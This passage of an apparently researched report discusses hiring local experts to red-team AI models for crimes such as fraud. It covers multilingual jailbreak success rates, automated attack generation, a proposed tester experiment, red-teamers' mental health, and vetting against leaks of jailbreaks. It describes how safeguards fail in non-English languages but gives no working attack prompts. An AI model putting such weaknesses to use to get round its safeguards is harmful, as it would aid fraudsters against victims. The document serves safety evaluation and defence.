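Two smaller observations are more useful for deciding whom to hire. Singaporean testers found that everyday Malay worked better than formal Malay translated from English. Vietnamese testers finished their easy challenges within 30 minutes, but the same approach worked less well when they tried it in other languages, including Malay. A developer would have missed the first finding if it had translated its English tests into formal Malay, and the second if it had assumed that a result in Vietnamese held across the region.

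Neither exercise tested local crime. The first came closest when a tester asked in Malay whether men or women were easier to deceive online and got the answer "women". Both exercises recruited people for their knowledge of a language or culture, so neither had a comparison group without that knowledge. The results show that local testers find problems, but not how many of those problems other testers would have found.

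### Joint tests by governments

A network of government AI institutes has tested models on crime more directly. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the network's second joint exercise, which tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages. The questions covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime such as money laundering, and attempts to override safeguards. On average, annotators found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in every language were within about 10–15% of those in English.

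That is a fairly small gap, but the institutes had translated the questions from existing tests. A translated question can show whether a safeguard that works in English also works in Telugu, but it is unlikely to reveal a fraud that exists only in Hyderabad. One of the Telugu privacy questions was about a man living in Yokohama. The Canadian institute, which graded the Cantonese answers, found that some questions no longer made sense under Canadian law. One treated a T. S. Eliot poem as protected by copyright, although its copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. Vij and colleagues conclude that literal translation is not enough and testers should adapt questions to each culture.

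The third exercise included fraud. The network first published it in July 2025, in *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The institutes tested two models as agents, able to use software tools to carry out tasks. They used 156 tasks in each of nine languages, about half on fraud and half on leaks of sensitive information. To pass a task with an openly criminal aim, the agent had to refuse it.

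The larger model passed about 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%. Overall, pass rates were only slightly higher in English than in the other languages, at about 40% for the two models combined. In Kiswahili, the larger model passed 49% of the fraud tasks and the smaller one 16%, so the choice of model mattered more than the language. There was a clear gap between English and Korean, though. When annotators compared the same tasks in both languages, 50 passed in English and failed in Korean, while only nine did the reverse.

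Kenya's institute wrote ten new fraud tasks, on subjects including phishing and impersonation. Nearly 70 others came from public test sets in English. In one task, the agent had to invent an identity and apply for an American Social Security number. The institutes adapted some tasks to local cultures, but Seah and colleagues acknowledge that they did not do this comprehensively. The researchers who wrote the English test sets therefore decided most of what eight governments and the European Commission could learn about fraud, probably without help from a Kenyan detective. Kenya's ten tasks show that an institute can start to fix this with modest work.

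The numbers are tentative because the institutes ran each test only once, and a difference of 2% amounts to about three tasks. Some failures were also unrelated to safety. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks, sometimes because the simulated tools did not work as real ones would.

### Scams, weapons and political manipulation

Some newer tests start with harms specific to a country instead of translating from English. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers ten countries, with 25 local types of harm for each. One South Korean example is fraud involving *jeonse*, the large lump-sum deposit a tenant pays for housing, in which a fraudster hides the debts on a property and takes the tenant's money. Translating a general question about rental scams would probably not produce this case.

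Their results do not support the rule that English is safest. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded 40.4% of the time in the American tests, 48.7% in the Indian ones, 63.8% in those for the United Arab Emirates and 33.8% in those for Türkiye. In the South Korean tests, attacks succeeded 45.3% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 61.8% against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a developer could not have predicted one model's result from the other's. These figures cover self-harm, hatred, social conflict and politics as well as crime, so they are not rates for fraud alone. Partial help also counts as a success. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

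Other studies deal with scams directly but cover few languages. *Fraud-R1* (2025) found that models, especially Meta's Llama models, resisted fraud attempts more often in English than in Chinese. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) used 18,648 simulated conversations in which one model played the fraudster and another the victim. The fraudster posed as a police or government officer, as in digital arrest, in 1,865 of them. The models playing fraudsters behaved differently in Chinese and English, which is a good reason to test each language separately. However, the scenarios were fictional, and a Chinese police scam may not resemble an Indian one.

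Models can also flag too many genuine messages as scams in regional languages. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 170 genuine emails and nine phishing emails, in English and translated into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi. The model wrongly flagged 2.4% of the genuine emails in English and an average of 24.1% in the other languages. Someone who asked it about a real warning from their bank could have been told it was phishing. A red-teamer who only attacks the model would not notice this, but a bank investigator probably would, because she deals with worried customers as well as criminals.

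*Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities* (2026) examined texts that models wrote to persuade particular groups. English texts contained the most safety messages and disclaimers, closely followed by German ones. Someone producing propaganda for an influence operation in another language might therefore meet less resistance from the model. *Beyond Speculation* (2025) found that the amount of AI-written text in real disinformation also varied considerably between languages and platforms.

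There is less evidence on weapons. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety test for Southeast Asia, covers weapons crimes, fraud and money laundering, and defines what makes a question specific to a culture. But its example of a weapons crime is making unlicensed firearms. Testing for gun trafficking would need people who know how smugglers move guns and what words they use for them.

### Can software replace local people?

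Local experts are expensive and hard to find, and software can run thousands of tests overnight. After the 2024 exercise, IMDA began looking for ways to automate its testing because human red teaming and annotation take many resources. The hardest part of the project was finding annotators who knew the languages and cultures, training them and checking their work.

Software can also suggest what to test. Choi and colleagues had a model search the web for harms specific to each country and propose ten for every category. A second model checked the proposals, and two native speakers helped choose the best five. People therefore selected the *jeonse* fraud test from a model's suggestions. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) describes an automated system that proposed attacks based on obscure cultural references, on the theory that safety filters might not recognize them.

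These examples show that automation can go beyond what someone has thought to test, contrary to what critics say, although it still depends a great deal on what people have written down. Cuevas, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *Anecdoctoring*, took 9,815 articles by fact-checkers in the United States and India, grouped the false claims into 501 wider stories, and had a model write disinformation requests based on each story. Several of the models they tested complied with more than 80% of the requests in English, Spanish and Hindi. The method worked in Hindi because Indian fact-checkers had spent years collecting the claims, but the data would not include a rumour about a broken well in a district no fact-checker covers.

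The same goes for fraud. Court judgments, police warnings and government statistics now cover digital arrest, so software with a search tool could probably write decent tests for it. But in the first weeks of a new fraud, only the victims, a few bank employees and the gang may know about it, and that is when a developer most needs local people.

*Victim as a Service* (2025) gives a small example of what software can miss. It describes a system built to pose as a victim and keep scammers talking. Some scammers used a code word by which Nigerian fraudsters recognise one another, and the system replied that it did not know the word. That was a good answer for a pretend victim, but software meant to detect when two fraudsters were talking to each other would have missed the clue.

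Most comparisons between people and software look at how they judge answers, which is easier to measure than how well they find new dangers. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) compared human and GPT-4o judgments of 300 answers in ten languages. People judged 164 safe and GPT-4o judged 150 safe. These totals are close, but people and GPT-4o could still have disagreed on as few as 14 of the answers or as many as 286.

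Better comparisons of software and human judgments check each answer. GPT-5.2 agreed with human annotators on 82.9% of the 700 attack responses that Choi and colleagues checked. Cuevas and colleagues measured agreement among two people and the study's software on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. Agreement was 0.962 on American material and 0.650 on Indian material. The Indian score was lower mainly because one person was much stricter than the other, who agreed with the software completely, so replacing the software with a third person might not have raised it.

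Software did less well in the government tests. In the second exercise, the judging model disagreed with people on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. A common mistake was to accept an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In the third, disagreement ranged from 15% to 36% for the better of two judging models, and was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The models were usually too lenient, and they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. An investigator who traces mule accounts would probably not make that mistake.

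Those judging models are now old, and current ones would probably do better, but researchers don't always use the newest model. *IndicSafeEval* (September 2026), a study of persuasive attacks in Indian languages, used Gemini 2.5 Flash as its judge in every experiment, citing scale and consistency. Those are real advantages, but a consistent judge can still be consistently too lenient.

Some human work adds little. In *Exploring the Limits of Audio-Based Detection of Turkish Phone Call Scams*, Eren, Cheung and colleagues (2026) used 100 pairs of recordings and transcripts to test whether models could tell scam calls from ordinary ones. The models did about as well with automatic transcripts as with ones a native speaker had corrected. A developer with a limited budget could skip the corrections and instead pay a Turkish investigator to identify the kinds of call missing from the collection.

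Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues (2026), in *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation*, treat the balance between scale and human expertise as an open problem. The evidence so far favours using software to produce variations and do much of the routine grading. There is much weaker evidence that software can find a local crime before people have described it, because none of these comparisons tested that.

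### Three causes of a gap

Suppose a developer's testers report five fraud failures in English and one in Telugu. The model might behave differently in Telugu, the testers might not know enough about fraud in Hyderabad, or they might have had too little time. Each cause needs a different remedy, and hiring investigators directly addresses only the testers' lack of knowledge.

Testers will find more failures if a model's safeguards work poorly in Telugu, but fewer if its Telugu is too poor to write a useful letter. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) warns that some models produced few harmful answers in languages such as Swahili probably because they could not write coherently. Choi and colleagues similarly found that, among 27 models built for local markets, those that resisted the most attacks also tended to give the most irrelevant or incoherent replies.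 A model that seems safe for this reason could become dangerous as soon as its developer improves its Telugu.

A final report may not show whether testers missed a danger for lack of time or lack of knowledge. In another invented example, a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 20 attempts on average. An investigator who always recognises the danger has a 40% chance of seeing it in 10 attempts and a 95% chance in 60. A tester who doesn't recognise it could read the same answer several times and mark it safe, so more hours would hardly help. Singapore's 2026 exercise gave people three hours for 14 challenges, or about 13 minutes each, so some of them may simply have run out of time.

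### An experiment to tell them apart

A developer could separate the three causes by measuring the model before it measures the testers. A panel of police and bank investigators would write 40 requests, each in Telugu and English, whose answers could help someone commit fraud in Hyderabad. Staff would run every request 50 times in each language, on versions of the model with and without safeguards. CSET has suggested comparing versions this way to test safeguards. If the version without safeguards gives useless answers in Telugu, the model is weak in Telugu. If it gives useful answers and the version with safeguards lets more of them through in Telugu than in English, the safeguards are weaker in Telugu.

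The developer would keep the panel's list secret and recruit 60 new testers fluent in both languages. Twenty would be fraud investigators with a day's training in attacking models. The other 40 would be experienced red-teamers with no background in fraud, and 20 of these, chosen at random, would get a day's briefing on local scams. Each tester would work alone for 20 hours, 10 in each language, in random order and for the same pay. Reviewers would read all the conversations, including answers the testers had not flagged, without knowing who had written them. This would show whether a tester had failed to produce a dangerous answer or had produced one and not noticed.

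If the unbriefed red-teamers started slowly but caught up with the investigators by the twentieth hour, they mainly needed more time. If they stopped finding new failures well below the investigators' level, they mainly lacked knowledge. The briefed group would be the most useful to watch, because if a day's briefing closed most of the gap, a developer could hire one investigator to teach 20 testers instead of hiring 20 investigators. The developer could also run automated testing twice, once with only a web search and once with the briefing notes, to see how much the notes added.

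The 1,200 hours of testing would cost about $92,000 at $77 an hour, the midpoint of Mercor's rate for experienced professionals. That is less than half the minimum salary of one Anthropic fraud analyst, though the training, the panel and the reviewers would add to the cost.

The design has weaknesses. Nobody can randomly assign people to a career in fraud investigation, so the investigators might do better than the red-teamers simply because they are more patient or more suspicious. The random briefing partly solves this by testing the knowledge separately from the person. The panel's list would contain only frauds the panel knew about, so the reviewers would also need to count dangerous answers that the list doesn't cover. A result for fraud in Hyderabad might not hold for gun smuggling in the Balkans, where people who know the trade are harder to recruit and have more to fear from talking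 about it.

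## How harmful is the work, and do safeguards help?

Each tester in that experiment would spend 20 hours playing a fraudster. A moderator reading a threatening message knows that somebody else wrote it, but a red-teamer has to think of the threat herself, pose as the person who would send it, and get the model to make it worse. She then reads the result, records how harmful it is, and starts again.

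A red-teamer who plays a malicious person in conversation with a model helps create the harmful material. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) call this work interactional labour. They worry particularly about moral injury, which is lasting distress from doing or witnessing things that violate one's own values. Much of the research they rely on concerns real violence. Studies of American veterans found more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in those who had killed someone, even after allowing for how much violence they had seen.

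Red teaming may be stressful even though a red-teamer hurts nobody and knows that she is talking to a machine. Pendse and colleagues support this with a virtual reality experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual learner whenever she got an answer wrong. The participants knew she wasn't real but still showed physical signs of stress. The signs were weaker, but still present, when the learner communicated only by text, which is closer to most red teaming. This is good evidence that pretending to do harm can be stressful, but not that the stress lasts. Otherwise, the researchers rely mostly on analogies with other professions, and they collected no new data on red-teamers.

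### What red-teamers report

The philosopher Evan Selinger and the lawyer Brenda Leong, who have both worked on red teams, wrote in the Boston Globe in 2024 that the work takes "a deep emotional toll". WBUR's introduction to a radio interview with them, *AI red teams see the internet's worst so we don't have to* (2024), adds that some testers were asking for more support. The crowdworkers who attacked Anthropic's chatbot in 2022 seem to have minded the work less. Anthropic measured their well-being, and Pendse and colleagues acknowledge that the workers felt positive about the tasks. But crowdworkers can usually leave a task they dislike for another, so those who stayed may have been the ones it bothered least.

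In a more systematic study in mid-2023, a Microsoft-led team surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or red-teamed models, interviewed 22, and then held workshops with 14 (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, *AURA*, 2024). Only nine survey respondents and seven interviewees did any red teaming, and most of them also did other content work.

One interviewee described reading white supremacist blogs to learn how the writers talk, then taking that language back to the team. A survey respondent called the job "scarring [their] brain for money". The researchers also found that being good at making a model produce harmful material could make a tester think worse of herself.

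The survey figures are less alarming than the quotations. On average, respondents rated their sleep between fair and good, and they rarely had nightmares or intrusive thoughts. Sleep was worse among people who spent more hours a week with harmful material (a correlation of 0.36) and among those who spent longer with it at a stretch (0.43). These correlations are moderate, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and long hours can harm sleep for reasons other than the material.

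Moral injury was among the three problems that participants were least inclined to recognise when the researchers presented their findings at the workshops. This is weak evidence that the researchers had overestimated it, because only one of the 14 participants described themselves as an AI tester, and moderators don't have to invent the material they read, as red-teamers do.

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it, at technology companies, universities and government projects. Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support. An outsourced tester said that "we have to take responsibility for maintaining our own mental health". Colleagues supported one another informally, but one participant felt guilty about adding to the others' distress. One company developing a therapy chatbot did arrange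 for counsellors to follow up with users who became distressed while trying it. Such a company could presumably offer its testers the same support.

A woman at an e-commerce company told the researchers that mostly men had tested AI-generated pornography at first. One man said the work had affected his sex life, and men who complained either moved to other tasks or left. Managers considered women more stable and less likely to quit, and gradually gave them all of this testing.

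This account comes from one participant, and only two of the 17 participants were women, so it describes one team and can't show how common this is. But the same thing could easily happen elsewhere. If a manager replaces testers who complain with testers who don't, complaints will fall even if the work is just as harmful, perhaps because the new testers need the job more.

### Clinical evidence from content moderators

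None of these studies diagnosed anyone. The best clinical evidence comes from content moderators. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 moderators recruited mainly in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. It also studied 19 moderators in the Seattle area, along with 26 people there who labelled data or did technical support. About 26% of the moderators in each group scored above a questionnaire's cut-off for probable PTSD. For depression, the figures were 48.5% of the international group and 42.1% of the Seattle moderators.

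Trained clinical interviewers then assessed the Seattle group. Five of the 19 moderators had passed the questionnaire's cut-off for PTSD, but the interviewers diagnosed it in only one. The questionnaire results are therefore a poor guide to how many moderators have PTSD, though someone who falls short of a diagnosis may still be suffering. Because the sample is so small, the true PTSD rate among similar moderators could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 26%. Three moderators had a current mood disorder, compared with none of the 26 other workers, but this difference had disappeared three months later. Nobody had assessed the moderators before they took the job, so some may already have been ill.

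Gauthier and colleagues think similar risks are emerging in red teaming, but they did not study any red-teamers. Red teaming may do less harm than moderation because moderators see real victims, often on video, while many red-teamers read text about invented ones. Red-teamers may also spend less time with harmful material. Those in the Microsoft-led survey spent a median of 15 hours a week with it, whereas most of the whole sample spent 30 to 40. However, red-teamers can't tell themselves, as moderators can, that they had no part in making what they see.

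The risk of harm also depends on the subject. A bank investigator who spends a weekend reading polite forged notices probably faces much less risk than someone testing for child abuse, though both projects might be labelled "sensitive". The Covalen workers and the people suing Scale AI, for example, described material about suicide and child abuse.

Nobody yet knows how common serious harm is among red-teamers. The samples are small, and the researchers found many of their participants through employers, personal contacts or volunteers, so they may have missed people who quit because the work hurt them. A large vendor could help to find out by paying independent researchers to give testers, including those who leave early, a short, confidential questionnaire before their first project, when it ends and three months later. The vendor should see only the combined results, because testers who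 feared losing work would have a reason to hide their symptoms.

### What local knowledge adds

The clearest evidence on testers with a personal connection to the subject comes from South Korea. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of universities outside Seoul, whom many Koreans regard as inferior to graduates of the capital's best universities. Each spent up to 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot express this prejudice. Many based their attacks on insults they had received or witnessed. One, a private tutor, had the model play a parent who disparages a tutor from a regional university.

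Participants rated their distress from 0 to 100 before and after the task, and it rose sharply. The effect size was 1.08, meaning the average rise was slightly larger than the standard deviation of the individual changes. Participants also became more conscious of the stigma and less confident that others valued their group, but their self-esteem as individuals did not change significantly. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five of the 20 participants. One participant found the model's insults harder to dismiss than one person's opinion because the model had learned from so many people's writing.

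Failed attacks could also be upsetting. One man whose attacks all failed felt ashamed of having repeatedly tried to make the model call him inferior. But others were proud of their work, 14 of the 20 wanted more time, and some found the model's refusals comforting.

The study had no comparison group, so part of the distress may have come from recalling discrimination rather than from using the chatbot. The second set of ratings came right after the task, so it can't show how long the distress lasted. Nobody later reported sustained distress, but the researchers had excluded seven applicants who already showed signs of trauma, such as disturbed sleep or constant alertness. An employer that screens less carefully might see worse reactions.

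In one documented case, the moderator Abrha recognised his home town in a bombing he had to review. A red-teamer could plausibly have a similar experience. For example, a model asked to make a fraud convincing might name the police station where the tester reported her mother's losses, a detail that a translator in Lisbon would take for fiction.

There is even less evidence about former victims, because none of these studies tested them. Traffickers forced Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil to pose as a woman called Ella, so playing a romance scammer for a developer would repeat part of his captivity. He might find this unbearable, or be glad to use what he learned against the gangs, and a recruiter shouldn't assume either reaction.

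He wouldn't necessarily have to play the scammer, though. He could tell the developer which tricks the gangs use and judge the model's replies, while someone else wrote the requests. One red-teamer told Zhang and colleagues that working from a prepared list was reassuring because "okay, I didn't come up with this". Prepared lists would not suit an expert hired to think of new attacks, but dividing the work could spare some people the part they find hardest, though it would not protect Koorimannil from distressing replies.

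### Warnings and the right to stop

Informed consent, a standard requirement in medical and psychological research, means that people learn the risks before they agree to take part. Kim and colleagues warned applicants in the advertisement, explained the risks again at the start, and promised full payment to anyone who stopped early. One participant stopped ten minutes early. In the Microsoft-led study, several workers said they had needed better warnings, and one called a job description for an opening on their own team "absurdly vague".

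A warning lets people refuse work that would hurt them, but these studies did not test whether it reduces distress among those who accept. Warnings may also be hard to write. *Locating Risk* (2025), a study of the people who design such tasks, notes that researchers have paid less attention to the risks of disturbing material than to low pay and insecure work.

Mercor at least promises this protection. In its listing for English and Urdu, it says it will tell testers the topics before they see any content, and it makes "higher-sensitivity projects" optional. All the work is in text, which also helps, since moderators often find images and sound harder to bear. But a topic as broad as "fraud" may not give testers enough warning. A tester whose father lost his savings to someone posing as a police officer would need to know that she might have to play that role.

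The right to refuse also protects contractors less if they lose money by using it. Mercor does not promise in the listing to pay people who stop, or to treat them equally when it fills the next project, so a contractor who depends on the income may carry on. A vendor could do as the Korean researchers did and pay for the whole session even if someone stops, which would cost about $42 for two hours at Mercor's lower rate.

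Kim and colleagues' trauma screening is harder for employers to copy. A counselling psychologist advised the team, which gave the people it excluded information about counselling. An employer who asked the same questions might reject anyone who had ever been ill, and applicants would soon learn to hide their symptoms. It would be fairer to let people assess themselves privately and choose a different task.

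### Hours and rotation

Conflict photographers and the journalists who work with their pictures sometimes treat traumatic images like radiation, which is more dangerous at higher doses. They write down their own warning signs, such as drinking more, missing deadlines or doubting the point of the job, and reduce their exposure when these appear. Many companies already limit moderators' hours for the same reason.

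The evidence for limiting exposure is reasonable but not conclusive. Earlier surveys of moderators linked more frequent exposure to greater distress, and the Microsoft-led survey linked longer hours to worse sleep. Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link between daily hours and symptoms, but most of their participants spent about four hours a day or less on distressing material, so the study had few heavily exposed people for comparison. Nobody has established a safe limit for red-teamers. The Korean participants were upset within 45 minutes, so even a strict daily limit would not prevent all distress.

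Contractors need limits on red-teaming hours more than employees do, because they have a financial reason to work long hours while a project lasts. They can also work for two vendors on the same day without either knowing. Mercor's Urdu listing does not mention a limit, although the company requires tracking software and could easily enforce one. If it did, it should offer other paid work, such as writing reports, to people who reach the limit, because they would otherwise lose pay.

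The idea of rotating people between kinds of work comes partly from social work. Researchers in that field recommended varied caseloads to prevent compassion fatigue, a loss of sympathy that can follow from dealing with the same suffering every day. Pendse and colleagues suggest rotation as a promising idea for red-teamers, but they did not test it.

Short projects rarely leave time for rotation, and moving a fraud investigator to hate speech would waste her knowledge. She could instead spend the morning attacking the model and the afternoon checking whether it gives victims good advice. The rota should apply to everyone. If only people who complain get to move, those who stay silent will end up with the worst tasks, as seems to have happened at the e-commerce company.

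### Coming out of the role

Harmful roles can continue to affect actors after they stop performing. Some who played patients with depression or cancer for medical trainees began to have similar symptoms. Theatre teachers therefore recommend "de-roling", a routine that reminds actors who they are apart from the character, and "debriefing", a conversation with others about how the role felt.

Pendse and colleagues adapt both for red-teamers. A tester could use a separate computer profile and name for her attacks, then stop using them when the session ends. She could also think of the fraudster as a separate person who works beside her. Journalists who handle traumatic images have a similar ritual of imagining that they are putting on a raincoat before they begin.

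These methods are cheap and sound sensible, but the evidence for them is mainly case reports and teachers' experience. The Korean study included a break with a breathing exercise, followed by an interview and debriefing. However, the researchers took their final measurements before the break, so the results can't show whether it helped.

A contractor can do some of this alone, but she may not get paid for it. In the Urdu listing, Mercor promises neither training in de-roling nor time for it. A vendor could add ten paid minutes of de-roling to every session, which would cost about $3.50 at the Urdu rate. It could also measure distress before and after to get a first indication of whether the routine works.

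### Colleagues and counsellors

Peer support is common among moderators, and there is better evidence for it than for de-roling. A study that Pendse and colleagues review found less distress among moderators who talked to colleagues. Distress was also lower where mental health services were available, but not significantly lower among people who used them. Counselling may still help, because the people who seek it are often the most distressed and could benefit from it but still feel worse than everyone else.

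Workers in the Microsoft-led study valued walks with colleagues, and one red-teamer liked group therapy because others described the same reactions. But talking can also distress the listener. One participant compared seeking comfort from family to exposing them to "second-hand smoke". Some moderators avoid counsellors for fear of traumatising them. Others fear the counsellor will report to their employer.

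All 67 people in the Microsoft-led survey said they had access to professional support, and about 72% had used it, including five of the nine red-teamers. But more than three-quarters of the respondents were full-time employees, and access may be much worse for people on less secure contracts. One interviewee said that well-being sessions "are not for vendors". *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), a study of risk warnings for crowdworkers, notes that these workers are less likely than full-time moderators to have institutional support, and that they have little recourse if the work harms them.

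Mercor promises "wellness resources" in the Urdu listing but doesn't explain what they are, so they could be counselling or a page of breathing exercises. The listing doesn't mention peer support, which is a serious omission for people who work alone. A paid weekly group call without managers would be an inexpensive way to provide it.

The counsellor's language probably matters, particularly for people hired for local knowledge. A tester in Hyderabad who speaks excellent English may still struggle to explain in English why a polite Telugu notice made her feel sick. A counsellor who knew Telugu but had never heard of digital arrest might not understand her reaction either. This is a reasonable inference, as none of these studies compared counselling in different languages. Pendse and colleagues recommend support that suits the culture of the work, including writing exercises for people who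 would rather not describe what they saw.

Paying for long-term care is harder. Pendse and colleagues point to the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA, whose members can qualify for health insurance by earning about $27,540 or by working more than 106 days, which need not be consecutive. A similar organisation could cover red-teamers who move between companies. But at $21 an hour, a tester would have to work about 1,311 hours to earn $27,540. Someone with 150 hours of projects in a year would fall far short of both thresholds, so a scheme for short-term testers would need a much lower one. Symptoms can appear after a project ends, so counselling should remain available for some months afterwards.

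### What an NDA lets a tester say

A non-disclosure agreement can cut a tester off from the people most likely to help her. If she isn't sure what it covers besides the attack itself, she may decide it is safest to tell nobody anything. Her family may then notice that she is sleeping badly but not know why.

Some evidence links this kind of silence to worse mental health. In the international group that Gauthier and colleagues surveyed, moderators who had told fewer people about their work had worse depression. Among moderators who had experienced trauma, those who had told fewer people also had worse PTSD symptoms. The link did not appear in the smaller American sample. Silence may not cause the illness, since depressed people often talk less. The researchers did not examine NDAs separately.

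Pendse and colleagues think that many NDAs may already allow red-teamers to discuss their feelings, as long as they don't reveal the attack. But a tester who can't afford a lawyer may not be sure that hers does. Doctors and therapists often discuss difficult cases with colleagues without identifying the patient, and a contract could set a similar rule. It could state that a tester may tell a therapist or doctor whatever is necessary for treatment, and may tell family and other testers what kind of work she does and how it affects her, but not the details of the attack.

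None of these studies tested a confidentiality exception for treatment, but it would cost almost nothing, and the therapist would also have a duty of confidentiality. Mercor doesn't mention one in the Urdu listing. Testers should be able to read the exception in a language they know well before they accept a project, because they may be too distressed to study a contract when they need treatment.

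## Can vetting prevent misuse without shutting out those who know?

A contract that lets a tester talk to her therapist should still keep details of the attack from criminals. Ahmad and colleagues count "information hazards" among the risks of red teaming. These are true pieces of information that could help someone do harm if they spread. Their example is a little-known jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards. Exposing it may help criminals misuse the model sooner. They recommend controlling the information, restricting access and disclosing flaws responsibly, but a developer still has to decide whom to trust with the information.

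### What a tester could misuse

A dishonest tester could misuse what she already knows, the weaknesses she finds, the harmful answers she collects, or her access to the model. Vetting protects against some of these much better than others.

Vetting does almost nothing about what a red-teamer already knows. A former bank investigator in Hyderabad already knew how gangs divide stolen money when a vendor first interviewed her, and she will still know it if the vendor turns her down. The risk is in what she writes for other people. A clear guide to a local fraud, meant for colleagues who have never heard of it, could teach one of them to commit it, so the developer should limit who reads the guide.

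A weakness in the model is new information, and its value to a criminal depends on how widely it works and how long it lasts. A prompt that gets the model to write one polite notice in Telugu is worth little to a gang that already has a good writer. A "universal" jailbreak, which works on many forbidden questions, could help thousands of people until the developer fixes it. Vetting helps here, and so does fixing the jailbreak quickly, because a dishonest tester can't exploit one that no longer works.

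Fixing the model doesn't remove answers that a red-teamer has already saved. Accurate instructions for making a dangerous pathogen could be useful to a terrorist for decades. A fraud script loses some of its value once the police have warned the public, although some victims will still miss the warning.

For most local crimes, the strongest reason to vet testers is that they may get access to an unreleased model or one without its usual safeguards. A tester with that access wouldn't need a jailbreak, and could ask for 400 fraudulent letters as easily as one. The developer also has more control over this access than over what the tester knows. It can record her requests, limit their number and close her account the same day.

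### OpenAI's biology bounty

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) probably has the strictest rules that a developer has published for outside testers. It opened in April, and participants had to find a single prompt that would make GPT-5.5 answer all five of the company's biosafety questions from a new chat without setting off its moderation. OpenAI invited people from "a vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers" and considered new applicants as they came in. An NDA covered every prompt, answer, finding and message. The first person to succeed would get $25,000, and OpenAI could pay smaller sums for partial success.

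In July OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a permanent private programme, added GPT-5.6 and raised the reward to $50,000. Applicants need a ChatGPT account and give their name, affiliation and experience on a short form. The form may well take less time than the 20 to 30 minutes that Mercor estimates for a marketplace application, but the bounty is stricter because OpenAI selects people for one dangerous subject and already has a list of those it trusts. It hasn't published how it came to trust them, so other developers can't easily copy the most important part of its vetting.

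The April contest used GPT-5.5 in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A hostile biologist with an ordinary account could have attacked the same model without applying, so vetting couldn't keep dangerous people away from it. Vetting could only control who took part in the contest, shared findings with OpenAI and received its money.

Pay may matter as much as vetting. At $21 an hour, the midpoint of Mercor's rate for Telugu, a tester would have to work about 2,400 hours to earn $50,000. A single digital arrest scam in Hyderabad brought a gang several times OpenAI's reward. Most testers would never sell a flaw to such people, but one who earns $21 an hour and expects no more work next week has less to lose. A developer could pay a bonus for serious findings on top of the hourly rate.

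Asking for an affiliation makes sense in biology, because most people who can judge a laboratory procedure have worked in a laboratory. It makes less sense for fraud, because some people who know it learned it in places no applicant would put on a form. A police constable could name her force, but Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil learned about fraud in a scam compound.

### What the usual checks can find

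Mercor's identity and background checks test an applicant's documents much more than their motives. Requiring an identity document makes it harder to use an invented name. Repeating the selfie video makes it harder to lend an account to someone else between projects, though it can't show who is typing during a project. Mercor's tracking software might help detect a shared account if it appeared to be in use from two cities.

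A criminal-record check finds only what is in the records the checker searches, under the name the applicant gave. It would pass a fraudster the police had never caught. American vendors also have to avoid paying people on the US Treasury's sanctions lists, so someone has to check names against those lists. Matching is harder for languages such as Telugu and Arabic, whose speakers may spell one name several ways in English, and a false match could delay an honest person's pay.

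The best recent evidence on how such checks fail comes from North Koreans who take remote jobs under false identities and send their wages to their government. IntelFusions' *North Korean fake workers move into healthcare and sales* (2026) summarises five suspected cases that the security company Huntress investigated this year. Two employees of one company submitted photographs of Chinese identity cards when they started work, and both photographs showed the same damage on the back because they were of the same card. A reviewer could have noticed this by comparing the two files, but would have found the fraud much harder to detect from one file alone.

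In the healthcare case, after a business partner became suspicious of three employees, investigators reviewed six months of their account records. Fewer than half of each account's actions fell within the expected working hours. Activity peaked at midnight UTC, which is nine in the morning in Pyongyang. The usual document checks came too early to reveal this pattern.

Interviews can fail too. *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations* (McKenzie, 2026) describes a recruit known as Jasmine, whom the researcher Hayden McKenzie followed after gaining access to a North Korean group's online workspaces. It reports that Jasmine had no technical skills and had never been interviewed for a job, yet within days the group had given her a false persona and booked her a meeting with a client's chief executive. The group had recruited her for her spoken English, to attend interviews and meetings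 while other people did the technical work. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that another group used AI in its interviews, so a vendor's AI interviewer could end up questioning another AI. The laptop farms in the title are computers that an accomplice keeps running in the employer's country so that workers abroad appear to be there.

It is hard to know how common this is. The start-up Endorsed found North Korean fraud patterns in half of remote IT applications (Gerut, 2026, *Half of remote IT job applications now carry North Korean fraud patterns*), but the company has a commercial interest in the problem, and an application that fits a pattern is not a proven fraud. *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes the spread to other professions.

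None of these reports describes a North Korean on an AI red team. The workers mostly seem to want wages, and many do the job they were hired for. But red-teaming vendors also hire strangers remotely, and someone who joined for the wages could still copy a jailbreak.

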